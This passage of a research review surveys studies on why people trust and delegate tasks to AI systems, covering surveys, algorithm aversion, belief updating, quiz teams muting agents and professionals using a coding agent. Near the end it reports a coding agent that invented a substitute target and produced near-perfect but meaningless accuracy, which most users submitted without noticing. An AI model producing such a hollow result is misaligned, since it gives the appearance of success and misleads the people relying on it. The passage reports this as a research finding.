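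Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) identify a different motive among people who manage others. Four preregistered studies examined whether leaders would let AI assistants handle particular interactions with employees. Leaders were reluctant in all four, and the consistent reason was that they felt their role required them to show employees that they cared. A desire to keep control of the interaction also contributed, but only in some contexts. One study found that the reluctance was specific to AI rather than a general unwillingness to delegate communication.

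A manager whose employee has lost her father might expect an AI to write a more graceful message than he could, yet write it himself because she would be hurt to learn that he had not. Neither a more accurate AI nor an explanation of how it chose its words would remove that reason. Similar concerns could explain why supervising undergraduates scored lowest in Cvetkovic and Bittner's survey, although the researchers also suggest that participants could not imagine how an AI would help.

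Raveendhran and colleagues studied an activity in which showing care is central, so their result does not imply that care outweighs trust when people delegate tasks like booking flights or cleaning data. The two motives can also overlap. If a job includes making an employee feel valued, a leader who thinks an AI cannot convey concern also doubts its ability to do that job.

The evidence about motivation is not entirely consistent. Workers surveyed by Shao and colleagues tended to have less desire to automate tasks they enjoyed, and respondents surveyed by Wheeler and colleagues tended to want less automation if they feared a less fulfilling life. But *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites a survey by Jin and Uchida in which users were more inclined to delegate difficult tasks when both trust and motivation were high. Motivation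 might have a different effect when tasks are hard, because people who care about the result may want all the help available.

### Comparing the surveys

| Survey | Sample | Trust measure | Outcome | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubars and Tan | 992 responses from US online workers | Belief in the AI's ability and value alignment, rated separately | Preferred AI involvement, four levels | Correlations of 0.48 to 0.59 |
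| Cvetkovic and Bittner | 93 people, mostly postgraduates | Trust factor based on the 2019 statements | Preferred AI involvement, four levels | Standardised coefficient of 0.652 |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 US adults who had used AI | Trust in an AI agent to complete the task | Share of the task the AI should do, five levels | 0.473 points per point of trust; odds ratio 3.03 |
| Shao and colleagues | 1,500 US workers | Lack of trust voiced in an interview | Wish for automation, five levels (not linked to the trust measure) | Named by 45.0% of the 28.0% who voiced concerns |
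| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 30,994 internet users in 35 countries | Trust in online information | Willingness to let AI fill four roles, four levels | Strongest predictor for every role |
| *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* | 56 people, 392 trials | Trust after seeing the AI's answer | Intended delegation | Odds ratio 14.97 within a person |

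The figures in the last column cannot be compared across rows, because the scales and the other factors in the analyses differed. An odds ratio of 14.97 therefore does not mean that trust mattered five times as much as it did where the ratio was 3.03. The trust measures also differed, ranging from an AI's ability on one task to the credibility of the internet.

The outcomes are easier to compare within two pairs of surveys. Cvetkovic and Bittner used the same four levels as Lubars and Tan, and Wheeler and colleagues asked almost the same question as Shao and colleagues. Even within these pairs, differences in the average answer could come from the choice of tasks.

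If Wheeler and colleagues' trust ratings were as widely spread as their automation ratings, their coefficient of 0.473 would stay the same after standardisation. That is lower than Cvetkovic and Bittner's 0.652, but the difference could come entirely from the methods. Wheeler and colleagues' regression controlled for many more factors, including the wish to let the AI lead. Cvetkovic and Bittner also seem to have used each person's average over several tasks, which reduces random variation and tends to make links look stronger.

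## Whether trust is more than perceived capability

The strongest measure of trust in these surveys is itself a belief about capability. In Lubars and Tan's survey, it was the statement "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task". A respondent who agrees may feel some general confidence in the AI, but she is mainly reporting that she thinks it can do the job. So although trust was the strongest predictor in most of these surveys, they can't show that people care more about whether they trust an AI than about what it can do.

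The later surveys have the same problem. In Cvetkovic and Bittner's survey of researchers, the statement about ability alone predicted desired AI involvement about as well as the whole trust factor, and Wheeler and colleagues combined trust and competence in one question. To compare trust with perceived capability, a survey would also need a question about capability alone, such as how many times out of ten the AI would do the task correctly. None of these three analyses included one.

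"Capability" could mean measured performance or perceived ability. Trust could predict delegation better than measured performance does and still add no predictive power beyond perceived ability. Whether perceived ability matters more than value alignment is a separate question.

### Perceived ability against value alignment

The 2019 survey has enough data for a rough comparison of these two beliefs. In the personal version, delegability correlated at 0.520 with perceived ability and at 0.481 with value alignment. But the two ratings also correlated at 0.70 with each other, as Lubars and Tan report, so each partly stands in for the other. In a regression with both predictors, the standardised coefficients depend only on the three correlations:

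*β*₁ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between the predictor of interest and delegability, *r*₂ is the correlation between the other predictor and delegability, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two predictors. The numerator subtracts the part of *r*₁ that arises because the two predictors are correlated. The denominator rescales the result to allow for the variation they share.

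- Perceived ability: (0.520 − 0.481 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.183 / 0.51 ≈ 0.36
- Value alignment: (0.481 − 0.520 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.117 / 0.51 ≈ 0.23

With 495 responses, the margin of error on each coefficient is about 0.10. Both coefficients are clearly above zero, but the difference between them could be due to chance. If the two ratings were just as closely related in the expert version, the coefficients there would be about 0.45 and 0.21.

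Beliefs about ability and value alignment together account for about 30% of the variation in delegability. Perceived ability alone accounts for 27%, so value alignment adds less than three percentage points. About 20 of the 30 points could be attributed to either belief, and no regression on these answers can determine how much is due to each.

If value alignment does contribute separately, trust is more than confidence in the AI's competence. Someone might think two AI agents are equally good at comparing mortgages but avoid one because a mortgage lender runs it. Lee and See's account of trust would predict this.

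However, a coefficient of 0.23 does not prove that value alignment contributes anything of its own. Lubars and Tan measured each belief with a single statement, and one-line ratings are noisy. If the ability rating captures a person's opinion of the AI's ability imperfectly, the value rating may pick up some of what it missed. A single underlying attitude could produce all three correlations if it correlated at about 0.87 with the ability statement, 0.80 with the value statement and 0.60 with delegability (0.87 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70, 0.87 × 0.60 ≈ 0.52 and 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48). Value alignment would then have a coefficient of 0.23 despite contributing nothing of its own.

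A model with a single attitude can fit many sets of three positive correlations, so this match is not evidence that only one attitude exists. However, Cvetkovic and Bittner's factor analysis does suggest a single attitude, because answers about ability and value alignment were both closely related to the same factor. A better test would measure each belief with several statements, or experimentally vary who owns an AI while keeping its accuracy the same.

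### Questions answered in one sitting

Respondents rated their trust and chose a level of AI involvement within a few minutes of each other. Psychologists worry about this because influences such as a good mood, a general liking for AI or the wish to appear consistent can affect both answers and strengthen the correlation between them.

The effect can be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that a shared influence of this kind produces 20% of the variation in each answer, and that people's real opinions about trust and delegation correlate at 0.40. If the influence is unrelated to those opinions, the answers will correlate at 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.52. Even if the opinions were unrelated to each other, the answers would correlate at 0.20. The correlation of 0.70 between perceived ability and value alignment may be too high for the same reason, especially because both statements begin with "I trust".

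A tendency to agree with every statement was probably not the main problem in 2019, because it would have affected responses to the interpretability statement too. A liking for AI is harder to rule out, because it could raise respondents' ratings of the AI's ability and values, and their wish to use it, without changing how much they want to know its reasons.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the two questions on different days or by recording what people do. They can also randomly assign participants different information about an AI's capability, then compare how much the participants trust it.

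### Changing how capable an AI seems

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran experiments of this kind on Mechanical Turk. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event, then predicted whether one would want to see the other again. After seeing a model's prediction, they could change their own. In the first experiment, 1,994 participants made 40 predictions each. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. All of them saw the same model predictions, so the model differed only in its stated accuracy.

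Participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate tended to follow it more often than those told a lower figure or none. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, and 4.9% of the variation in how much they said they trusted it. Halfway through, participants learned their own score and that the model had been right 80% of the time. In the second half, these shares fell to 1.4% and 0.8%, though both effects remained statistically significant. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

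In a second experiment with 757 participants, some saw a model that was right only 55% of the time. Once they knew this, it no longer made a detectable difference whether they had first read that its accuracy was 60% or 90%. A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, varied the model's accuracy in the first 20 cases (55%, 80% or 100%) and then gave everyone the same predictions for the next 20. The earlier accuracy significantly affected how often participants followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants compared the model's score with their own and usually trusted it more if it had done better.

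Perceived capability therefore affects trust, and the survey correlation is unlikely to come entirely from asking both questions at once. But Yin and colleagues measured whether participants took advice, not whether they delegated tasks, and the effects were modest. Even before the feedback, stated accuracy explained less than 10% of the variation in trust, perhaps because participants interpreted the same percentage differently or had different attitudes to algorithms.

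*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found a more consistent pattern with larger differences in accuracy, comparing classifiers that were right about 3%, 76% and 97% of the time. Users trusted every system in a more accurate group more than any system in a less accurate one, and accuracy influenced trust more than how faithfully the explanations reflected the model.

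People's trust in a system can nevertheless change when its performance does not. In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deception, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trusted a machine's predictions more if they saw any statement of its accuracy, even one of only 50%. That effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. Participants had apparently taken the mere presence of a figure as a good sign.

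In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), by contrast, participants who corrected an image-detection model trusted it less than those who did not. The researchers found that changes in the model's accuracy had no significant effect on trust. Correcting the model also lowered participants' impressions of its accuracy, so trust in this experiment diverged from measured performance but not from perceived ability.

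It is therefore unsurprising that, in Shao and colleagues' survey, experts' ratings of AI agents were only weakly related to what workers wanted to automate.

### Refusing the better forecaster

People sometimes turn down a system after seeing that it does better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked participants whether to tie their rewards to an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. This was a real act of delegation, because they had to choose before seeing the forecasts. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a human who was worse at the task, even if they had seen it beat the human.

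These participants had good evidence about measured performance and did not follow it. But they may still have chosen the forecaster they believed was more able, because their confidence in the algorithm had fallen. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Someone might expect the human to learn from the mistake and the algorithm to repeat it. She would then choose the human because she expected better forecasts, even though the algorithm had performed better so far.

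In 2020, Dietvorst and Bharti suggested another explanation, that people become less sensitive to forecasting errors as the errors get larger (summarised in Antoniou, 2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*). For example, suppose an algorithm is always off by 5, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 12 otherwise. The algorithm is better on average, because the human's average error is 6. But someone who feels that missing by 5 is almost as bad as missing by 12 may prefer the human, who at least has an even chance of being exactly right. She can judge the accuracy of both forecasters correctly and still choose the human, for a reason that a question about the AI's general ability would not reveal.

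People are not averse to all algorithms. According to Yin and colleagues, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people trusted predictions about musical hits and romantic matches more when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own prediction.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how much people use algorithms in general. A person may favour an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing a few errors. Both choices could then depend on how good the person thinks the algorithm is.

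### Subjective, medical and moral decisions

People's reluctance also depends on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Their evidence came from four online studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. They attribute the reluctance to a mistaken belief that algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks require. *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of this research, explains that consumers think machines share human logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do worse at tasks that people approach intuitively.

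If that is right, much of what looks like a dislike of algorithms is doubt about their ability. Two of Castelo and colleagues' results support this. People trusted and used an algorithm more when the researchers made the task seem more objective. They also used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms' emotional abilities seemed more human. Respondents to the 2019 delegability survey had similar doubts about social and creative tasks.

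It is less clear that doubts about ability explain refusals in medicine. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being patients who had received advice about an operation. They followed the advice more often if it came from a doctor than from a computer. Some may have thought the computer less competent. Others may have wanted somebody who could answer for the decision or who would care if the operation went badly. Their choices alone do not show which reason they had.

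Antoniou cites a 2018 study by Gogoll and Uhl that found people reluctant to delegate moral decisions to a machine. This reluctance is even harder to explain in terms of ability. A weather forecast can be checked against the weather, but people often disagree about the right answer to a moral question, so they have no agreed record by which to judge a machine. They may also object to a machine making the decision at all, even if it always chose as they would.

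### Separating low expectations from dislike

Antoniou, an economist at the University of Cyprus, has a model that separates these explanations. In the model, a person evaluates a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. She may prefer the human's work because she believes humans are better at the task, or because she dislikes accepting work from an algorithm. For two pieces of work that look equally good, her aversion to the algorithm is:

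*w* × (*μ*H − *μ*A) + (*c*A − *c*H)

The two *μ* terms are her beliefs about the average ability of humans (H) and algorithms (A). The two *c* terms are her dislike of accepting work from each. The weight *w* is how much she relies on her general beliefs when judging a particular piece of work. It equals *τ*q / (*τ*q + *τ*η), where *τ*q is the precision of her expectations and *τ*η is the precision of her evidence about the work. The weight is close to 1 when she can hardly tell whether the work is good, and it falls towards 0 as the quality becomes obvious.

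Better evidence therefore reduces any aversion that comes from beliefs about ability, but has no effect on dislike. Suppose she expects humans to be 2 points better than algorithms, and her extra dislike of algorithms is worth 0.5 points (both figures are invented). When the evidence is as precise as her expectations, *w* is 0.5 and her aversion is 1.5. When the evidence is nine times as precise, *w* is 0.1 and her aversion is 0.7. Her aversion can't fall below 0.5, however precise the evidence is.

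In March 2025, Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant judged whether five answers to economic questions were right and earned 50 pence for every correct judgement. Some read that economists had written the answers, some read that AI chatbots had, and others were told nothing about the source. The answers were identical. Half the participants had questions with clear mathematical answers, and the rest had questions about policy or uncertain outcomes, where general beliefs about humans and AI should matter more.

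Antoniou found no evidence of aversion in either group. Participants did not accept significantly more of the answers they attributed to economists than of those they attributed to chatbots, even on the more subjective questions. They may have thought economists and chatbots about equally able and had no particular dislike of either. Low expectations of humans could also have offset a dislike of AI, but Antoniou saw no sign of this.

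The experiment is better at detecting low expectations of AI than dislike of it. Participants earned money by judging answers accurately, so anyone who marked a correct answer as wrong out of dislike for chatbots would have lost money. They could also read each answer before judging it. A person may accept that a chatbot has answered a question correctly and still refuse to let it manage her savings, because then she would have to trust it with decisions she hasn't seen.

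In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents wanted no AI in about one in six evaluations, even though the question assumed that an AI could do the whole task. If respondents took the question literally, these refusals cannot have come from doubts about whether the AI could finish the task. But some respondents may still have doubted how well the AI would do it.

Antoniou also cites two recent experiments on choosing between humans and algorithms. In Germann and Merkle (2023), investors had no strong preference for either and concentrated on the returns. In Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, but they still used it too little. Beliefs about ability seem to explain part of this second result, though participants may also have doubted the information or disliked the algorithm for other reasons.

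### Attitudes as AI improved

AI systems improved greatly between 2019 and 2026, but the share of answers rejecting any AI involvement stayed between 15% and 19% in the surveys by Lubars and Tan, Cvetkovic and Bittner, and Wheeler and colleagues. The share choosing full automation rose from about 8% to 15%.

These figures concern delegation, not trust, and the surveys differed too much in their samples, tasks and answer options to establish a trend. Still, the 2026 respondents, who had all used AI, would probably have refused less often if measured capability were the main influence. They may not have thought AI had improved much at these tasks, or many of the refusals may never have depended on AI's ability.

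## How trust turns into an act of delegation

A person who trusts an AI still has to decide whether to give it a particular task. She compares how well she thinks the AI would do the task with how well she thinks she would do it herself, then delegates it or keeps it. Once she sees how the AI did, she revises her belief about it and uses the revised belief in her next decision.

The surveys mostly measured what people believe about the AI. Those beliefs may be enough to predict what people say they want, but what people do also depends on their opinion of themselves and on what they have just seen the AI get right or wrong.

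### Comparing the AI with oneself

John Lee (the Lee of Lee and See) studied this comparison in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), and in a 1994 article of the same name with Neville Moray. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In Lee and Moray's account, operators tend to choose automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence is higher.

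Suppose Ana and Ben each need to translate a supplier's contract from Portuguese, and both expect an AI to get 80 of every 100 clauses right. Ana, who grew up in Lisbon, expects to get 95 right herself, while Ben, who took an evening course, expects to get 50. Ana translates the contract herself because she expects to do better than the AI, and Ben delegates his because he expects to do worse. A survey that measured only trust in the AI would give them the same score. If a better model led them both to expect 90 correct clauses from the AI, their trust scores would rise but neither would act differently.

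This rule is based only on expected performance. Ana may delegate anyway if checking the translation is quicker than writing it, and Ben may do the work himself to improve his Portuguese.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked both beliefs through 7,200 decisions. The 240 participants, all US adults, did ten rounds each of finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

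When Biswas and colleagues put both ratings into one regression, each additional 10 points of belief in the AI was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and each additional 10 points of self-confidence with about 14% lower odds (calculated from their coefficients of 1.92 and −1.54). The researchers conclude that beliefs about the AI were the main influence. If people subtracted one rating from the other, the coefficients would be equal in size with opposite signs. But each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.3, so the difference in size could easily be due to chance, and the results fit Lee and Moray's account fairly well.

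The link is also looser than a strict rule would imply. By these coefficients, someone with a 50% chance of delegating would have only about a 64% chance if her belief in the AI rose by 30 points.

Self-confidence had no detectable effect on the first decision in each task, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. In the personal version of the 2019 survey, where respondents had not seen the AI at work either, confidence in human ability did not correlate with delegability. Perhaps people don't seriously compare themselves with an AI until they have seen how both perform.

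### Misjudging one's own ability

People can delegate badly even when they judge the AI correctly. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener and colleagues (2022) asked people to classify images and let them pass some to an AI. Participants delegated poorly, and algorithm aversion could not explain it. The researchers traced the problem to participants' misjudgement of their own ability, because people who cannot tell which images they will get wrong do not know which ones to hand over.

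Suppose an AI classifies 80% of images correctly, whatever they show, while a participant gets 95% of the easy half right and 50% of the hard half. If she keeps the easy images and delegates the hard ones, the combined score is 87.5%. If she can't tell which are hard and delegates half of the images at random, the score drops to about 76%, below the 80% she would get by delegating everything. She trusts the AI equally in both cases and delegates the same number of images. More information about the AI would not help her choose which images to delegate, because she doesn't know which ones she is likely to get wrong.

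### Learning from the outcome

Biswas and colleagues had scripted the AI's answers so that it was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. This let them compare participants' changes of mind with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. Under that rule, a belief about the AI's accuracy should change after each answer by

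(outcome − belief) / (*n* + 1)

where the outcome is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and *n* is the number of earlier answers the belief is worth. Suppose Carla thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. If the next answer is wrong, her belief should fall by 60/10, or 6 points, to 54%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires, which would leave Carla at 57%.

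The shortfall adds up over repeated answers. If the AI gets three of ten answers right, as in the grammar task, Carla's estimate would fall from 60% to about 44% under Bayes' rule (with *n* rising by one after each answer). If it fell only half as far, it would be about 52%. If she expects to get half the answers right herself, she would still be delegating when she should have stopped.

To estimate *n*, the researchers asked participants how their belief would change if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Many replies were unusable, for instance because they implied more faith in the AI after a mistake. The strictest check left 3,430 changes of belief and gave a rate of 0.52. Looser checks kept up to 6,560 and gave rates of 0.47 to 0.49, so the result does not depend much on which replies the researchers excluded.

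Participants also carried beliefs from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher their belief in the AI was at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some participants may have rated AI highly throughout, but stable optimism cannot explain why the AI's accuracy in the previous task predicted belief at the start of the next, since the order of the tasks was random. That analysis left out participants' earlier ratings.

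Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational choice, because the scripted accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the others. With a real system, it is more sensible to carry some of that judgment over, because a model that plans badly may well reason badly elsewhere. This becomes a problem when someone who has seen an assistant write a dozen good emails assumes its tax advice is equally good.

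A general readiness to trust also had an effect, mainly on people's initial expectations. Participants who scored a point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation expected the AI to be about 8 points more accurate at the start of each task. Such general expectations may also explain why trust in online information predicted willingness to delegate in Yankouskaya and colleagues' survey, where respondents had no particular system to judge.

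### When quiz teams let an AI answer unseen

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced quiz players who worked with real AI systems in contests they wanted to win. Unusually, it recorded both delegation and advice adoption by the same people. The 23 players formed nine teams and played 24 games in two tournaments, one in person and one online. Entrants to an open competition had built the 16 AI agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each team drafted two agents before a round, knowing them only by nicknames such as RodeRunner and Magicarp.

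Players delegated to AI agents in the opening part of each cycle, when a moderator read a question whose clues gradually became easier. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost the team 5 and shut it out of the question. The agents answered without consulting anyone, so players who left an agent active were trusting it with their team's only attempt. They could also mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent interrupted a question about Christ to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

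Gor and colleagues count 387 recorded responses as delegation decisions, but only about 150 of them involved muting an agent. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the agents did worse, and tended to let them answer on literature and military history.

The draft results are consistent with this. Teams had received no information about the agents' past performance, but the in-person teams' preferences correlated at 0.76 with the points the agents earned. For online teams, the correlation was 0.57, which is not significant with only eight agents.

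To judge the muting decisions, the researchers calculated the best strategy for someone who knew every question and every agent's answer in advance. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, and these eight achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. The other team was strong but muted too readily and lost points its agents would have won. These figures are estimates because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if an agent had not interrupted with a wrong answer.

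Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. A team can still get most of the benefit of muting a bad agent even if it acts a few questions late. If an agent loses its team one point per question on average, muting it after four of 20 questions still saves 16 of the 20 points it would have lost.

Muting too early was rarer but more harmful, because those decisions came 9.8 questions too soon on average, or about half a game. Gor and colleagues also report that the average muting decision came 3.4 questions too early, which does not fit their other figures. If 18% of decisions were early by 9.8 questions, they could make the overall average at most 1.8 questions early.

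The late decisions resemble Carla's slow loss of trust in the grammar checker, and the early ones resemble algorithm aversion. Both can occur in the same group, so a finding that people trust an AI too much or too little on average may describe few of them well.

### When the same teams could see the answer

A team that answered the opening question correctly earned three more, which the players worked on together. They first agreed on their own answer, then saw an answer from each of their two agents, with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. This produced 1,440 adoption decisions. Muted agents still made suggestions at this stage, so a team could refuse to delegate to an agent but still take its advice.

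The players' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents at random would have scored 59.4%. The players failed to switch in 3.9% of the cases where they were wrong and an agent was right, and abandoned their answer in 1.7% of the cases where they were right and at least one agent was wrong.

Most failures to switch came from teams that overrated their own answer. Teams passed up correct advice in 16.9% of cases when they were confident in a wrong answer, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure. When one agent repeated a team's mistake and the other gave the right answer, the team kept its wrong answer in 64.5% of the 31 cases. Knowing more did not make a team better at using AI. Some strong teams took too little advice, and some weak ones took too much.

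A researcher with quiz experience watched the recordings and noted the reasons players gave for changing their answers. Gor and colleagues attribute 54.8% of these changes to agreement between the agents, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge and 4.4% to the agents' explanations. Confidence scores accounted for 2.2%, and teams that relied on them did little better than chance.

The figure for explanations probably understates their influence. The recordings capture only the reasons players spoke aloud, so they miss cases where a player silently found one explanation more convincing. The agreement category also includes every case where the team adopted an answer that both agents gave, even if the players read the explanations first. When the agents disagreed, explanations accounted for 9.8% of choices and the players' own knowledge for about three-quarters.

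Some explanations seem to have helped. Teams dropped wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, the agent Magicarp agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player preferred the second agent's citation, which came from the question itself, and the team switched to the right answer. But the researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally, so agents that cited clues may also have been better agents or had easier questions.

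Players did not always respond to the most informative features of an explanation. Quotations were among the best predictors of which answer they chose, while the best predictors of whether the answer was right included coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question, as rated by a language model.

Over successive rounds, teams improved from 27.1% to 75.0% at picking the right agent when the two disagreed. Each round had its own theme, so differences between the questions may explain part of the improvement.

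Players choosing between agents' answers could compare the answers with each other and with what they knew, but when deciding whether to leave an agent active, they relied mainly on its record. An explanation could influence that decision only by shaping their opinion of the agent on earlier questions.

### How well reported trust predicts behaviour

Gor and colleagues inferred trust from what teams did, whereas the surveys measured self-reported trust but not behaviour. To connect self-reported trust to behaviour, researchers have to collect people's ratings and then observe what the same people do.

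Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had done this for automation. They use "dependence" to mean behaviour, roughly equivalent to reliance. They found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was on average "quite low", and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. By contrast, the 2019 survey found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 between trust and stated preference.

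Lee and Moray's account would predict some of the gap. Suppose people act purely on the difference between trust and self-confidence, and that the two vary independently across people. The correlation between trust and that difference is

*σ*T / √(*σ*T² + *σ*S²)

where *σ*T and *σ*S are the standard deviations of trust and self-confidence. If the two vary equally, the correlation is about 0.71. If self-confidence varies twice as much as trust, it is about 0.45. Noisy ratings would reduce it further, as would any other influence on behaviour. A low correlation across people is therefore compatible with trust having a real effect on each person's choices.

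The link between trust and use may also depend on the kind of automation. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), Patton distinguishes static automation, such as an always-present aid, from automation introduced dynamically. People rely on an always-on alarm by acting when it sounds, but switching on an autopilot is much closer to delegation. An average across such different acts could hide a stronger link in one of them.

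People who rely on an AI more do not necessarily rely on it well. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people can do this. Two doctors might trust a diagnostic system equally and each accept its advice in 70 cases out of 100. If the system was right in 70 cases, one doctor may have accepted exactly those, while the other accepted 20 wrong diagnoses and rejected 20 correct ones.

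All 22 studies concerned advice adoption. Twenty recruited people without relevant expertise, and seven used simulated systems instead of real AI. Most asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, so researchers could see what the advice changed. This method does not work for delegation, because people who delegate a task usually have not produced their own answer. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, as Gor and colleagues did for muting.

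### What professionals said and did with an AI agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared how much people said they usually delegated to AI with how much they were observed delegating on a longer task. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to complete a data-science exercise that the company had used in hiring. The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, and all used the same coding agent. Beforehand, they rated how involved they usually were when working with AI, from 1 (the agent works autonomously) to 5 (the human is fully involved). Two researchers then rated each session on the same scale.

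What participants said about delegation was only weakly related to how involved they remained. The discrepancy came mostly from the 12 participants with less data science expertise, who rated their involvement about one point higher on average than the researchers did. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The eight experts' ratings differed little from the researchers' on average, although some experts overrated their involvement and others underrated it. One designer had described his work with AI as human-led but sent the agent only two prompts during the session. The first included the full text of the exercise and asked for a plan, and the second asked whether the result met the requirements.

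This mismatch does not prove that people misreport their own habits. They rated their usual work, and the exercise was unfamiliar to many of them. One expert who normally looks only at an agent's summaries said he would start more manually with data he did not know. The sample also had only 20 people. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate link between what people said and what they did could have gone undetected.

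Another designer's session shows how low confidence in one's own ability can override distrust. She reported the lowest trust in AI of all 20 participants, yet left the implementation to the agent because she did not know how to do it herself. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she explained. "But I need to." She would probably count as unwilling to delegate on a survey.

Participants who had reported more trust beforehand were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53), but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. The measure of trust included comfort with delegating, and people with more expertise tended to score higher on it, so these correlations do not isolate trust as an attitude.

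How much people actually delegated mattered more to the result. Participants who stayed more involved produced less complete work (−0.59) but understood it better (0.73). Two designers finished every required part of the exercise but then scored zero on questions about what they had made.

The exercise also shows how the last step of the decision, learning from the outcome, can fail. Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent tended to invent a substitute measure from other columns in the data, then predict it from the same columns, which made the accuracy nearly perfect but meaningless. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it.

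The quiz players and the participants in Biswas and colleagues' study learned almost immediately whether the AI had been right, yet they still revised their beliefs slowly or at the wrong moment. Ma and colleagues' participants received no such feedback. A user who mistakes a flawed but polished result for a success has reason, from her point of view, to trust the agent more next time. Ma and colleagues add that current agents make it increasingly easy to waive approvals and suppress interruptions, and each approval a user waives removes a chance to catch a mistake.

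## Experiments with explanations of predictive models

Quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments seldom gave an AI's explanation as their reason for changing an answer, but the researchers did not vary the explanations. Other researchers have randomly assigned who sees an explanation. Most of these experiments used predictive models, which output a number or a label, such as an apartment's price or "positive review", rather than fluent text like a chatbot's.

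An explanation can affect people's trust, their reliance on the model and the accuracy of their answers by different amounts. In most of the experiments, participants saw the model's prediction before they settled on an answer, so the experiments measured whether people took advice, not whether they delegated the task.

### Explanations compared with feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared explaining an AI's predictions with simply telling people whether the predictions had come true. They ran the same experiment with 800 people on Mechanical Turk and 711 on Prolific, another website for paid online tasks. As in Yin and colleagues' experiments, participants predicted the outcome of speed dates. They estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that each couple would want a second date, then went through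 the same couples again with an AI's estimates beside them and could revise their own. They could earn up to $5 extra for accuracy. The AI was about 79% accurate on couples not in its training data.

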